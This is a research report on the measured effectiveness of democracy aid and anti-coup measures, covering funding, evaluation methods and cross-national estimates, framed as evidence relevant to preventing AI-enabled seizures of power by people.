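# How well democracy assistance and anti-coup interventions work, and what this implies for preventing AI-enabled seizures of power

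## What democracy assistance and anti-coup interventions are

Democracy assistance, also called democracy aid, is foreign aid that a government or international body gives specifically to support democratic institutions, elections, courts, media or civil society. Anti-coup interventions are steps that outsiders take to discourage or undo a coup, which is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. Both became ordinary parts of foreign policy after the Cold War. The United States was the largest funder of democracy assistance until 2025, when it cancelled most of its programmes.

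"Democracy promotion" is a broader term than "democracy assistance". Leininger (2022), in *International Democracy Promotion in Times of Autocratisation*, notes that writers often use "assistance" only for peaceful, non-coercive support, while "promotion" can also include diplomatic pressure, sanctions, trade terms and, for some authors, military intervention. Statistical studies usually measure only aid, so their findings about "democracy promotion" often apply only to aid.

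### The tools and the reasoning behind them

Aid is the tool that can be traced through government budgets. GAO's *Democracy Assistance* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists the six official American categories: rule of law, good governance, political competition, civil society, independent media and human rights. An agency gives a grant to a non-profit or a company, which might then train procurement officials to spot fraud, help a town council raise revenue, or coach civic groups in lobbying. The reasoning is that courts, auditors, reporters and watchdog groups need skills and money to restrain a leader, and that a leader who dislikes restraint will not provide either.

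Much of this work needs the host government's cooperation. Nine of the 12 awards that GAO reviewed in El Salvador, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia included help to government bodies. When some of those governments reportedly acted against democracy, the US agencies paused that help and moved money to non-governmental groups, without having planned for the switch.

Election observers work over a shorter period. They watch some combination of registration, campaigning, voting and counting, then publish an assessment. Their presence should make fraud harder to hide, and opposition parties, courts and donors can act on their findings. *European Democracy Support Annual Review 2025* (Youngs, Viudes Egea and colleagues, 2026) counts eight full European Union missions in 2025, in countries including Bangladesh and Honduras, and six follow-up missions elsewhere.

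Political conditionality makes aid, trade or membership depend on a government's political conduct. It assumes that the government wants the benefit more than it wants to abuse its power. In July 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a law that weakened the independence of Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies. The EU suspended nearly €1.5 billion in aid, and Zelensky eventually withdrew the measure. Ukrainians were also protesting in the streets at the time, so this case doesn't show how much the money mattered.

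Democracy sanctions are penalties for coups, electoral abuse or repression, intended to restore democratic rules. Many now target individuals with asset freezes and travel bans, on the theory that a general or an election commissioner will hesitate if they could be punished personally. Governments that impose sanctions jointly must agree on them. Youngs and colleagues describe how Hungary and Slovakia opposed EU sanctions on Georgia's ruling party in 2025, and six member states imposed their own travel bans instead.

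Regional organizations can also suspend members. The African Union does this after an "unconstitutional change of government", a legal category that includes coups, incumbents who refuse to leave after losing an election, and constitutional changes that prevent power from changing hands. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, can add economic sanctions. Under suspension alone, a junta loses its seat at meetings and some standing with lenders. The larger hope is that the prospect of isolation will deter officers from attempting a coup.

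Some foreign efforts to protect democracy don't appear in aid statistics because they don't involve grants. *What Future for International Democracy Support?* (Carothers, Kleinfeld and Youngs, 2025) cites American pressure on Brazil's armed forces not to back Jair Bolsonaro's attempted coup around the 2022 election. The United States applied this pressure through military contacts and phone calls.

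### Building, protecting, deterring, reversing

These tools serve different ends, so evidence that one of them achieves one end is of little use in judging the others. Leininger separates democracy support, which helps a country become more democratic, from democracy protection, which counters autocratization (a substantial decline in a country's level of democracy, sudden or gradual). Support is cooperative, but protection can also involve coercion. For example, a donor might train journalists in critical reporting in an autocracy that is opening up. Where the government has already jailed the journalists, it may make more sense to help the last independent court. In 2022, Leininger thought donors had not yet developed a set of methods for protection. *International democracy promotion across two waves* (Leininger 2026) still treats the shift from support to protection as a gap in the research.

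Coups need separate treatment because they happen quickly. A five-year civic education grant can do little once soldiers have surrounded the palace. To deter a coup, outsiders must make a threat that plotters believe before they act. To reverse one, outsiders must get people who already control the barracks and the treasury to give them up, even though those people may face prison if they do. A threat that would deter a coup can therefore fail to reverse one.

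Anti-coup rules also do little about an elected president who packs the courts and harasses the press through steps that look lawful, because the rules protect the sitting executive. The African Union's wider category covers some of this on paper, but a biased electoral law is much harder to identify than a military takeover.

### How researchers score success

Most cross-country studies rely on one of three indices. Freedom House, an American non-profit, asks 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, scores each from 0 to 4, and adds the scores for a total out of 100. It labels countries Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Older studies often use its earlier scale, which ran from 1 (the best) to 7. Freedom House also runs democracy programmes with US money, and Carothers and colleagues list it among the organizations that the 2025 cuts devastated.

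Polity is an academic dataset that scores countries from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Its coders base each score on how the country chooses its chief executive, what constrains that person, and how open political competition is. Its last main release stops at 2018, which limits its use for recent events.

The third source is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from several experts per country and adjusts statistically for those who rate harshly or generously. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five components: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression and suffrage. V-Dem publishes the index on a scale from 0 to 1, given here as 0 to 100 for readability. Half of the score is a weighted average of the components and half is their product, so a low score on one component reduces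 how much the others add. A country with zero for clean elections and full marks on the other four components scores 37.5, and a country with 80% on every component scores about 56. The same improvement in, say, press freedom therefore raises the index more in a country where the other components are already strong.

All three are national scores, and a project that trains 40 judges will rarely show up in them even if the training was excellent.

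Researchers measure coups by counting attempts and successes. The widely used list by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne treats an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The number of attempts is the natural measure of deterrence, but it leaves out plots that officers abandoned because they feared sanctions. The list also leaves out presidents who cancel elections to stay in office, because nobody has unseated the executive. Democracy indices record that kind of seizure as a fall in a country's score.

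Reversal is harder to define. Many studies measure it by whether elections follow within some number of years, which is easy to code but can mislead. Gabon held a presidential election in April 2025, less than two years after its coup, and the general who led the coup won. A strict definition would require the ousted government's return, or at least an election that the coup's leaders could lose.

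### Who pays, and how much

American democracy aid focused largely on Latin America in the late 1980s and later expanded worldwide, according to *Trends in Democracy Assistance* (Azpuru, Finkel and colleagues, 2008). *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson, 2011) reports that resources for this aid rose by more than 500% between 1990 and 2003. Carothers (2014) reported that spending had shrunk by 28% during Barack Obama's presidency.

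Before 2025, US money for democracy assistance came through three main channels: the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the State Department, and the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private non-profit funded mainly by Congress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that USAID and the State Department accounted for about 90% of a budget of roughly $3 billion a year. NED was small, but its appropriation grew from about $117 million in 2014 to $315 million in 2024, according to Devex's *How the US government let support for democracy unravel*.

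Totals for US democracy assistance vary because they may count the money Congress directs, the money agencies allocate, or the money actually spent, which leaves the Treasury later, if at all. The main published figures come from the Government Accountability Office, the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026), and *When Aid Fades* (2025), a study by the Global Democracy Coalition, a network of democracy organizations.

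| Period | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2018 | about $2.2 billion | Allocations, USAID and State | GAO |
| Fiscal 2022 | about $3 billion | The same, with extra money for Ukraine | GAO |
| Fiscal 2023 | about $2.4 billion | The same | GAO |
| 2020–2023 | $2.2 billion a year on average | Disbursements, all agencies | Global Democracy Coalition |
| Fiscal 2025 | $2.9 billion | Sum Congress directed, before later cancellations | Congressional Research Service |
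| Fiscal 2026 | $2.175 billion | Sum Congress directed | Congressional Research Service |

People disagree about what counts as democracy assistance. Twining (2025), the president of the International Republican Institute, which NED funds, told a House subcommittee that the $2.9 billion figure was inflated and that true democracy assistance came to about $660 million. He had an interest in separating that core from the programmes then under attack, but his objection has merit. Good governance, civil society and rule of law took about 70% of the allocations that GAO examined, and a programme to improve local services can count as democracy aid under those headings. When a study finds that "democracy aid" has no effect, the average may therefore include a lot of ordinary administrative help.

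### The American withdrawal

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Democracy and Human Rights Assistance* (2025), President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause on nearly all US foreign assistance on 20 January 2025. A review of that assistance ended in March with mass terminations. In July the Secretary of State announced that USAID had stopped implementing foreign aid, and Congress, at the administration's request, cancelled part of the money it had already approved. The State Department closed most offices of its democracy and human rights bureau.

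The Global Democracy Coalition estimates that the US government terminated 1,677 awards for democracy, rights, governance and peacebuilding, or 69% of the total. At USAID the share was 97%. The terminated awards were worth about $14 billion in total, but that is the full value of multi-year grants, much of it already committed, so it isn't comparable to an annual budget. The coalition also used a broad definition and warned that official lists contradicted one another. Carothers and colleagues estimated the money cut rather than the number of awards, and judged in July 2025 that the administration had probably eliminated more than 80% of US democracy aid.

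The administration withheld NED's funds, but NED sued and survived. In August 2025 a court ordered the government to stop withholding the money. The organizations around NED fared worse. In *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?*, Kirby (2026), a former employee of the International Republican Institute, writes that the institute dismissed 85% of its staff worldwide in 2025 and closed most of its overseas offices.

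Diplomacy changed along with the budget. The Congressional Research Service cites a reported July 2025 policy that generally bars the State Department from commenting on the fairness of foreign elections. The November 2025 National Security Strategy appears to be the first since the Cold War that does not aim to promote democratic values globally.

Congress has restored much of the funding on paper. It appropriated $2.175 billion for fiscal 2026, three-quarters of the earlier sum, and a separate $315 million for NED. For fiscal 2027, the House committee's bill keeps the $2.175 billion and trims NED to $296.1 million. The House passed its spending bill in July 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House*, 2026). But an appropriation does not guarantee that the money reaches anyone. Youngs and Carothers (2026), in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support*,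 found that the State Department was only starting to clarify how it would spend the money it had.

### Other donors in 2026

Youngs and Carothers find that European democracy aid has not risen overall to fill the gap. They report that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have all cut theirs since early 2025, and that Britain has cut democracy aid more deeply than other aid. These cuts are part of a wider fall in total aid from the main donor countries, which dropped by 23.1% in 2025, to $174.3 billion, according to the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development's *OECD preliminary 2025 ODA data*. The United States accounted for three-quarters of that drop.

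European donors set aside small sums for democracy compared with what the United States used to spend. According to Youngs and colleagues, the EU allocated about €84 million to human rights and democracy work abroad in 2025 and €145.7 million to civil society organizations. Sweden spends around €76 million a year. The EU also aims to devote 20% of its country and regional programmes to democratic governance and human rights, so a broader count of democracy spending would be much higher. Its proposed budget for 2028–2034 would end more than thirty years of guaranteed funding for democracy and human rights abroad.

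There are exceptions. The European Endowment for Democracy, a small and flexible grant-maker, received twice as many applications in 2025 as in 2024 and approved 30% more grants. Switzerland made democracy one of its main foreign policy goals but cut its total aid. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have modestly strengthened their commitments, and Youngs and Carothers describe them as cautious about confronting other governments.

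### Why the record bears on AI

Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to gain illegitimate control of a state or more, so people who want to prevent one have no direct cases to learn from. The largest body of evidence on deliberate outside efforts to stop seizures of power comes from the history of democracy assistance and anti-coup policy, which includes decades of spending, many attempted coups and a smaller number of careful experiments. This evidence concerns soldiers, presidents and election officials, and AI could change how much a would-be ruler needs their cooperation. But it is still a starting point for estimating how tractable the AI problem is, because it records what happened when outsiders tried to restrain people who were determined to take or keep control.

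## Why their effects are hard to measure

To measure an intervention's effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, called the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Suppose a country scores 50 on the Electoral Democracy Index, receives aid for five years and then scores 56. The aid may have raised the final score by 2 points, if the country would have reached 54 without it, or lowered it by 2 points, if the country would have reached 58, and the published scores would be the same in both cases.

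Researchers can't observe how an aided country would have changed without aid, so they estimate it from a comparison, such as countries that got no aid. The estimate is accurate only if the aided country would have changed by the same amount as the comparison, which is usually not the case because of how donors choose which countries to aid.

### How donors' choices bias the comparison

Selection bias arises when the places that receive an intervention already differed from other places in ways that affect the outcome. In the invented example below, only the donor's choice of countries varies. Aid always adds 2 points over five years, and the scores of unaided countries do not change.

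| Where the donor sends aid | Change without aid | Change with aid | Change in unaided countries | Apparent effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries already improving | +6 | +8 | 0 | +8 |
| Countries in decline | −6 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

A researcher who compares aided with unaided countries would overstate aid's benefit fourfold in the first row, and in the second would conclude that aid damages democracy.

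Helping troubled countries can also make aid look more effective than it is. If a country that normally scores about 50 drops to 44 in one bad year, it will probably recover somewhat on its own. A donor who arrives at the low point will appear to have caused the recovery. So even if we know that a donor favours countries in trouble, we can't tell whether the estimated effect of aid is too high or too low unless we know whether the trouble would have lasted without the aid.

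When choosing where to run democracy programmes, USAID sometimes picked the poorest or most war-damaged parts of a country, sometimes picked the most promising, and sometimes divided the regions with another donor, according to the National Research Council's *Improving Democracy Assistance* (2008). The sociologist Pamela Paxton, who had found a positive link between USAID's democracy funding and democracy, later asked whether the agency had funded only "good bets", according to the Mershon Center's *Evaluation of the Impact of USAID Democracy and Governance Programming* (2007). The follow-up study by Finkel and colleagues tried to correct for this possibility and still found a positive average effect.

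### Small sums, long delays and blunt measures

Even with a perfect comparison group, the effect might be too small to detect. USAID spent an estimated $8.47 billion on democracy programmes in about 120 countries between 1990 and 2005, an average of roughly $4.4 million per country per year. Recessions, wars and splits in ruling parties can change a country's politics far more than a programme of that size.

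The effects may also come late. The National Research Council cites the political scientist Michael McFaul's argument that years of aid to Ukraine's media, courts and civic groups had little or no visible effect on President Leonid Kuchma's regime. When Kuchma's side tried to control the election of his successor, the institutions that donors had strengthened helped to challenge the attempt. A study that ended a year earlier would have missed this effect. But defenders of any failed programme can use the same reasoning to claim that its benefits are still to come.

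The National Research Council judged the democracy indices available in 2008 adequate for sorting countries into democracies, autocracies and cases in between, but "severely inadequate" for tracking small changes in how democratic a country is. In 2004, Freedom House gave 58 countries its best score for political rights, so their scores could not show any further improvement. The seven components of Freedom House's scores for 2007 were also so closely correlated, at 0.86 or higher for every pair, that the council doubted whether raters had judged each one separately.

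V-Dem's newer index is finer-grained, but it also relies on experts' judgement. Little and Meng argued in 2023 that media alarm about democratic decline might influence such experts, many of whom live in the United States. A reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, points out that 72% of Freedom House's analysts were outside the United States in 2022. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since analysts abroad can read the same news.

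Like the American figures, international aid statistics use loose categories. Niño-Zarazúa, Gisselquist and colleagues (2020) note in *Effects of Swedish and International Democracy Aid* that the broadest definition of democracy aid includes weather services, fire brigades and prison administration. About a third of Swedish aid fits that definition, but only a tenth fits a narrower one limited to things like elections, media, civil society and human rights.

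Individual projects would be easier to assess than whole countries if the people running them measured what the projects changed. Mostly they have counted activities, which can't show whether, for example, a court's rulings became more independent. CIPE, an American organization that runs democracy programmes, conceded that most people in the field had relied on anecdotes and on figures such as the number of people trained. GAO found in 2009 that the State Department's standard indicators generally counted activities or immediate results.

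The donor that funds a project usually also pays the evaluator. According to USAID Learning Lab, the agency's staff typically managed evaluations, and outside contractors carried them out. The lead evaluator was not allowed to have financial ties to the organization running the project, but still depended on USAID for the contract. This gives evaluators a reason to avoid embarrassing a client, though it doesn't prove that they slanted their findings. The National Research Council also saw few rewards for anyone who looked for failures.

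### What the National Research Council found

USAID commissioned the 2008 study to learn how to evaluate its democracy work better. The study committee sent teams to Albania, Peru and Uganda to look for baseline data, meaning measurements from before a project began. The teams had limited success finding it for places that had received aid and found none for places that hadn't. The committee concluded that USAID's records could not support impact evaluations of its past projects.

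A team divided the USAID mission's democracy work in Uganda into 10 activities and scored the data plan for each from 1 to 10 on how well it could be used to measure the activity's impact. Nine plans scored 1 and the other scored 2. One plan for judging grants to civic groups relied mainly on asking people whether the projects had been helpful. It included nobody who had gone without a grant, and the project ran during an election, when political activity would have risen anyway. USAID had designed the plans for managing projects, so the low scores don't mean that its staff had done their jobs badly.

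The team also judged that USAID could have randomized five of the 10 activities and found another comparison group for four more. USAID staff had generally assumed that such methods were rarely feasible. The committee acknowledged that the scoring was subjective and covered a single country.

The National Research Council called the lack of well-designed impact evaluations perhaps the most significant deficiency it had observed. It recommended a five-year initiative under a senior USAID official, with its own budget, to test three or four common types of project and two or three of the assumptions behind the agency's work. The tests would run in several countries and use random assignment where possible. Congress and the executive branch would have to agree not to punish staff for discovering that a programme didn't work. The Council thought that finding half to two-thirds of programmes effective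 should count as good news.

The committee also wrote that repeated studies had shown democracy assistance to be effective overall, citing Finkel and colleagues. Mitchell Seligson, one of Finkel's co-authors, sat on the committee, and USAID had paid for both the cited work and the committee's study. The committee's criticism of USAID's evaluations is more persuasive, because neither the agency nor the committee had an obvious interest in exaggerating it.

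USAID responded by designing impact evaluations for six missions and supported more over the following decade, but they remained rare. USAID's *DRG Learning Digest* counts 173 outside evaluations of democracy, human rights and governance work from 2016 to 2020. These cost over $47 million, less than 1% of programme spending. Most were one-off reviews based on about three weeks of interviews and group discussions, often with no baseline. An internal study of 100 reviews across the agency found that nearly a third included questions that only an impact evaluation could answer.

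More studies now exist, but few cover countries where democracy is declining. Lwamba, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of democracy and freedom interventions in democratic backsliding contexts*, searched 1,867 studies and found 197 that examined projects run during a period of democratic decline. They selected these studies by the timing of the projects, so many may not have tested ways of stopping the decline. *Promoting and protecting democracy through development cooperation*, an outline of an unfinished review by Germany's aid-evaluation institute, DEval, also says far less is known about protecting democracies than about building them.

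### What each research design can show

Most cross-country studies use regression with controls, which compares democracy scores among countries that received different amounts of aid but are alike on the other things the researcher measured, such as income and past scores. In the invented example above, controlling for whether reformers had just taken office might remove much of the bias. But donors also act on information that no dataset contains, such as an ambassador's hunch that the new justice minister is serious about reform. Controlling for something that aid itself affected can also make the estimate worse. For example, a study that controls for the number of civic groups will miss any benefit that came through those groups.

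Fixed effects compare each country with itself over time, so permanent features such as colonial history drop out of the comparison. Researchers usually also remove shocks that hit every country in the same year. In the simplest version, called difference-in-differences, they subtract the change in a comparison group from the change in the treated group. If attendance at town meetings rises from 10% to 15% of residents in project towns and from 10% to 12% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. The invented donor above broke that assumption by choosing countries based on where they were heading, so fixed effects would reproduce both wrong answers in the table.

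An instrumental variable is something that changes how much aid a country gets but has no other connection to its politics. For example, a donor's budget might grow for purely domestic reasons. If some recipients each get an extra $10 million as a result, and their democracy scores then rise by 1 point more than those of countries that got nothing extra, the implied effect is 0.1 points per million dollars. Selection bias is no longer a problem, because the recipients' prospects didn't cause the increase. But the method assumes that the budget affected democracy only through aid. A donor that spends more may also send more diplomats or threaten more sanctions, and their effects would be counted as effects of the aid. Statistical tests can't fully settle whether the assumption holds, so readers have to judge how plausible it is.

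Randomized trials assign the intervention at random. With enough participants, the treated and untreated groups will be alike on average even in ways that nobody measured, which statistical adjustment cannot guarantee. The treatment must still not spill over from one group to the other, as FSN Network's *Impact Evaluation Methodology Crib Sheet* (2023) explains. If a project pushes corruption from a treated village into an untreated one, comparing the two will exaggerate the benefit.

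Randomized trials also need many units. A donor can randomize among 200 villages, but Albania has only one inspectorate for its High Council of Justice. For a single institution, the National Research Council recommended measuring outcomes for as long as possible before and after the project, and checking whether anything else could explain a sudden shift. Trials therefore provide much less evidence about the national institutions that check a president's power than about local projects.

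Process tracing is the main method for studying single events. The researcher reconstructs the sequence of decisions in a case and looks for evidence that would fit one explanation and contradict the others. For the American pressure on Brazil's armed forces in 2022, a researcher would want to know whether commanders had refused to join a coup before the American calls came, and what reasons they gave one another in private. Good evidence can rule out an explanation, but researchers can't use it to estimate an average effect, and the result depends on whether they thought of the right rival explanations and could get the documents. Case studies of democracy aid have also rarely examined failures or places without aid, so together they can make success look more common than it was.

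### The problem of rare events

Coups are so uncommon that even an ideal comparison would take decades. Suppose they strike in 4% of country-years (one country observed for one year) and a policy halves that to 2%. Researchers conventionally want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when a policy does nothing, and that detects a real effect of the expected size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. The standard formula for the number of observations in each group is:

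n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 25 countries under the policy and 25 without it, collecting 1,140 country-years in each group would take about 45 years, which is longer than the time since the Cold War ended. By then one group would have had about 46 coups and the other about 23.

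The 4% is a round figure for illustration, and these numbers rest on generous assumptions: that every country in a group is equally at risk, that the policy is fully in force from the first day and equally effective throughout, that countries' risk did not affect which of them got the policy, and that each country-year is independent of the others. Coups cluster in particular countries, so 45 years of data from one country contain less information than single years from 45 countries. If each country either has the policy for the whole period or never has it, a correlation of 0.02 between years in the same country would nearly double the number of observations needed. A regional anti-coup rule also usually covers every member at once, so there are no members without it to compare against.

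A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If the policy cut coups by a quarter instead of a half, each group would need about 5,300 country-years of data.

This affects how to read a null result, an estimate that researchers can't statistically distinguish from zero. With the same 50 countries and only 10 years of data, the test would detect a real halving of coups about one time in four. The other three times, researchers would find no significant effect even though the policy had prevented half of all coups.

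## Cross-national statistics on democracy aid

In 2007, Finkel and colleagues published the most influential estimate of what democracy aid achieves. Earlier statistical studies had mostly measured total foreign aid, which combines election monitoring with roads and vaccines. Finkel and colleagues instead used 38,822 USAID budget records to separate the agency's democracy spending from the rest. They covered 165 countries from 1990 to 2003 and left out 30 rich democracies, which usually give aid rather than receive it.

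### The estimate for 1990–2003

Their main outcome was a country's Freedom House score. They combined the two older ratings, for political rights and civil liberties, into one scale from 1 to 13, on which 13 is the most democratic. They then fitted a growth model, which gives every country its own starting score and its own yearly trend. The estimated effect of aid is how far a country rises above its own trend line in years when it gets more money. In simplified form:

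score = starting score + trend × years since 1990 + 0.026 × aid + other influences

Aid is measured in millions of dollars, averaged over the current year and the one before. The analysis also accounts for factors including economic growth, democracy in nearby countries, political violence, civil war and other kinds of aid. Each extra $1 million of democracy aid was associated with a score 0.026 points higher, an estimate clearly distinguishable from zero. On the Polity scale, the increase was 0.047 points, almost the same relative to the length of the scale.

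The average country in the sample received $2.3 million a year, counting the many cases in which a country got nothing. At that level, the model's estimate of aid's effect is 2.3 × 0.026, or about 0.06 points. At $4.4 million, roughly what USAID spent per recipient country, the estimate would be 0.11 points.

The average country's score was already rising by 0.04 points a year. The paper describes $1 million in aid as raising the expected yearly change by 65%, but in its equation aid raises the level of the score without changing the trend. A country that starts at 6.87 and gains 0.04 a year reaches 7.07 after five years, or 7.13 if it also gets $2.3 million every year. Aid puts it about a year and a half ahead of where it would otherwise be, and continuing the aid doesn't widen that lead. When the model also let earlier aid or earlier scores affect the current score, the estimated effect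 of sustained aid grew to between 0.036 and 0.054 points per $1 million. Even at the higher figure, $2.3 million a year raises the average country's score by only 0.12 points.

The effect also looks small beside ordinary variation between countries and years. Democracy aid had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about $6 million, and an increase of that size went with a rise of 0.04 standard deviations in the Freedom House score. The equivalent figure was 0.07 both for democracy in nearby countries and for state failure, which includes civil war and violent regime change.

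The team also compared spending on each type of programme with scores for the part of democracy that USAID wanted it to improve, using indices on which the average country scores 50 out of 100. Each extra $1 million of election aid was associated with an election score 0.22 points higher, and civil society and media aid were also associated with higher scores in their target areas. But each extra $1 million of human rights aid was associated with a human rights score 0.75 points lower, the largest association in either direction.

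The paper discusses three explanations. First, donors may send human rights money to places in crisis, but the paper treats this as doubtful because the result survived a correction for it. Second, the money may help local groups document abuses that would otherwise go unreported, which makes the record look worse even if the government's behavior hasn't changed. Third, governments may respond to outside pressure by cracking down harder. Only the third would be a harm, and the data can't distinguish it from better reporting.

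### Whether aid causes progress or follows it

Selection bias could still explain the main result if donors favoured countries that were about to improve. Finkel and colleagues pointed out that USAID often did the reverse. It regularly gave Egypt $30–50 million a year, though Egypt scored only about 3 out of 13, and it wound down its work in successful countries such as Poland and Costa Rica. If this pattern held, the model would underestimate the effect of aid.

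They then re-estimated the effect in several ways. A fixed-effects model gave 0.031 points per $1 million. An instrumental-variables model gave 0.021. One of its instruments was the number of times the *New York Times* mentioned a secretary or assistant secretary of state in connection with the country, as a proxy for US interest in the country. Another method, which uses earlier values of aid and democracy as the instruments, gave 0.018.

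These results are all positive and fairly close to the original 0.026. But American attention can involve more than grants, as in 2003, when Iraq had 345 such mentions, one of the highest counts in the data, and the United States invaded it. The newspaper measure still passed the study's statistical tests. A follow-up by the same team, which added 2004 and controlled for an "Iraq effect", still found a positive link, strongest in the countries with the greatest social and economic need, according to Vanderbilt University's *U.S. assistance for democracy building still working* (2007).

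Steele, Pemstein and Meserve (2020), in *Democracy Promotion and Electoral Quality*, kept the aid data and the model but changed the outcome, and found a more troubling result. They reasoned that if aid works by strengthening institutions, the institutions themselves should show improvement. They used V-Dem's ratings of eight specific aspects of elections, including the accuracy of voter registers, the capacity and independence of election commissions, vote buying and election violence. Only the rating for government intimidation of voters and opponents clearly improved with aid. Yet V-Dem's overall indices rose with aid, with the Electoral Democracy Index increasing by about 0.17 points out of 100 for each $1 million.

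It is odd that aid is associated with better democracy overall but not with improvements in the specific things it funds. Governments may behave better because they want the money to continue, which would fit the drop in intimidation. The benefits may also have come through civic groups, which the study didn't measure. Or better democracy may lead to more aid, instead of the other way around.

To look into this, they identified 45 cases in which a large rise in aid came a year before a large rise in democracy. Many of the rises in democracy had obvious causes other than aid, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, the end of apartheid in South Africa and the end of Sierra Leone's civil war. The countries in the 45 cases received nearly 51% of all democracy aid in the data. They also compared countries that had just become more democratic with weighted mixtures of similar countries that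 had not. American aid tended to rise after an improvement of 5 points or more on the 100-point index. But the estimate was noisy and the pattern disappeared when they included only improvements of 20 points or more, so they gave it little weight.

The lack of a link between aid and election quality isn't decisive either. V-Dem rates election quality only when a country holds an election, and the researchers repeated the last rating until the next one, which makes gradual improvement hard to detect. Their results weaken the usual account of how democracy aid works more than they weaken the claim that it has some effect.

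### The drop after 2001

USAID later funded an update. *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018) covered 145 countries and measured democracy with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. For 2001 to 2014, it found that $10 million a year in aid was associated with a score about a third of a point higher on a 100-point scale. According to its summary, the same amount was associated with a score about 7 points higher between 1992 and 2000. Samantha Power repeated both figures in *Foreign Affairs* while heading USAID, according to Democracy Digest.

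The 7-point figure is probably a mistake. The team's regression table for the earlier period gives 0.10 to 0.11 points per $1 million, or about 1 point per $10 million. Neither the report's other tables nor the estimates from the older data give a figure near 7.

| Estimate | Period | Scale | Change per $10 million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finkel and colleagues, 2007 | 1990–2003 | Freedom House, 1 to 13 | 0.26 points (2.2% of the scale's range) |
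| The same | 1990–2003 | Polity, −10 to +10 | 0.47 points (2.4% of the range) |
| Steele and colleagues | 1990–2003 | Electoral Democracy Index, 0 to 100 | 1.7 points |
| Finkel and colleagues, 2018, summary | 1992–2000 | The same | about 7 points |
| The same, regression table | 1992–2001 | The same | 1.0 to 1.1 points |
| The same, regression table | 2002–2014 | The same | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
| The same, newer aid data only | 2001–2014 | The same | 0.2 to 0.3 points |

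The rows use dollars of different years, so small differences between them mean little. But the summary implies that democracy aid lost more than 95% of its effectiveness after 2001, while the regression table that compares the two periods directly implies that it lost a bit more than half. Even that smaller decline is uncertain, because it was only marginally significant in one of the team's two main models and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the other. The same researchers called the decline dramatic in a later paper, *Effects of US Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2014* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2020).

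Part of the fall may come from a change in the data. For the 1990s, the team had records of what USAID planned to spend, and from 2001 they had records of what it committed, including later cancellations. They averaged the two sources for 2001 to 2007, when they overlapped. If either source is a less accurate measure of the aid that reached a country, the estimated effect will usually shrink towards zero. The team said they couldn't tell whether the fall was real or caused by the change in data.

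Iraq and Afghanistan may also partly explain the smaller estimate for 2001–2014. American democracy aid to Iraq averaged $399 million a year over the four years counted for 2010, far more than other countries received. The main model assumes that the hundredth million dollars does as much good as the first, so a few enormous programmes with poor results can lower the estimated benefit of aid for every country. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the benefit of each extra dollar shrink, going from nothing to $10 million a year was associated with a rise of 1.4 to 1.7 points even in 2001–2014, as large as the estimates for the 1990s. But a different model that accounted for how much aid a country had received over the previous four years gave a rise of only half a point for the first $10 million.

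Reverse causation remained a problem in the update. The team tried several instruments, including changes in the value of the dollar, and their more credible versions gave estimates of 0.17 to 0.29 points per $10 million. But these versions all failed the standard test of whether the instruments might be related to democracy through some route other than aid.

### Where aid seems to do less

According to the update, the returns to aid diminish. An extra $10 million was associated with an increase of about half a point in a country that had received no recent democracy aid, a third of a point in one where USAID had been spending $100 million a year, and a quarter of a point at $200 million. Somewhere between $200 million and $300 million, the researchers could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They had looked for diminishing returns in their 2007 article and found none, probably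 because few countries then received such large sums.

They also reported that democracy aid has less effect where the United States gives a lot of security aid. This would make sense if generals and ministers conclude that the United States values their cooperation more than their elections. But the evidence is weak. The difference was not statistically significant when they measured security aid as a country's share of the American total, and it was significant in only one of their two main models when they measured it in dollars. The effect of democracy aid became indistinguishable from zero at about $4 billion a year in security aid, a level that only Iraq, Afghanistan and Poland reached.

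The most important condition for preventing seizures of power is whether a country is already losing its democracy. The team identified 45 episodes of autocratization between 2001 and 2014, and their summary said aid had a greater effect outside these episodes. Their tables support this only for V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers individual liberties and the constraints that courts and legislatures place on the executive. Even for that index, only one of the two models gave a clear result. On the Electoral Democracy Index, the estimated effect was about the same inside and outside the episodes, though much less certain inside them. The study therefore provides little evidence that aid helps during these episodes, though it doesn't show that aid fails, and the weakest results concern the institutions meant to restrain a leader.

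The timing of aid didn't seem to matter much, though donors often hope that money has the most influence just after a regime falls. The team compared how countries fared after 41 transitions to democracy. A country that received $84 million a year around its transition would be expected to follow nearly the same path as one that received $7 million.

The researchers tested more than a dozen conditions, most of them in several models, so some of the patterns will be due to chance. For instance, aid appeared to work much better in former French colonies than in former British ones, which nobody had a strong reason to expect in advance.

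### European aid and civil society channels

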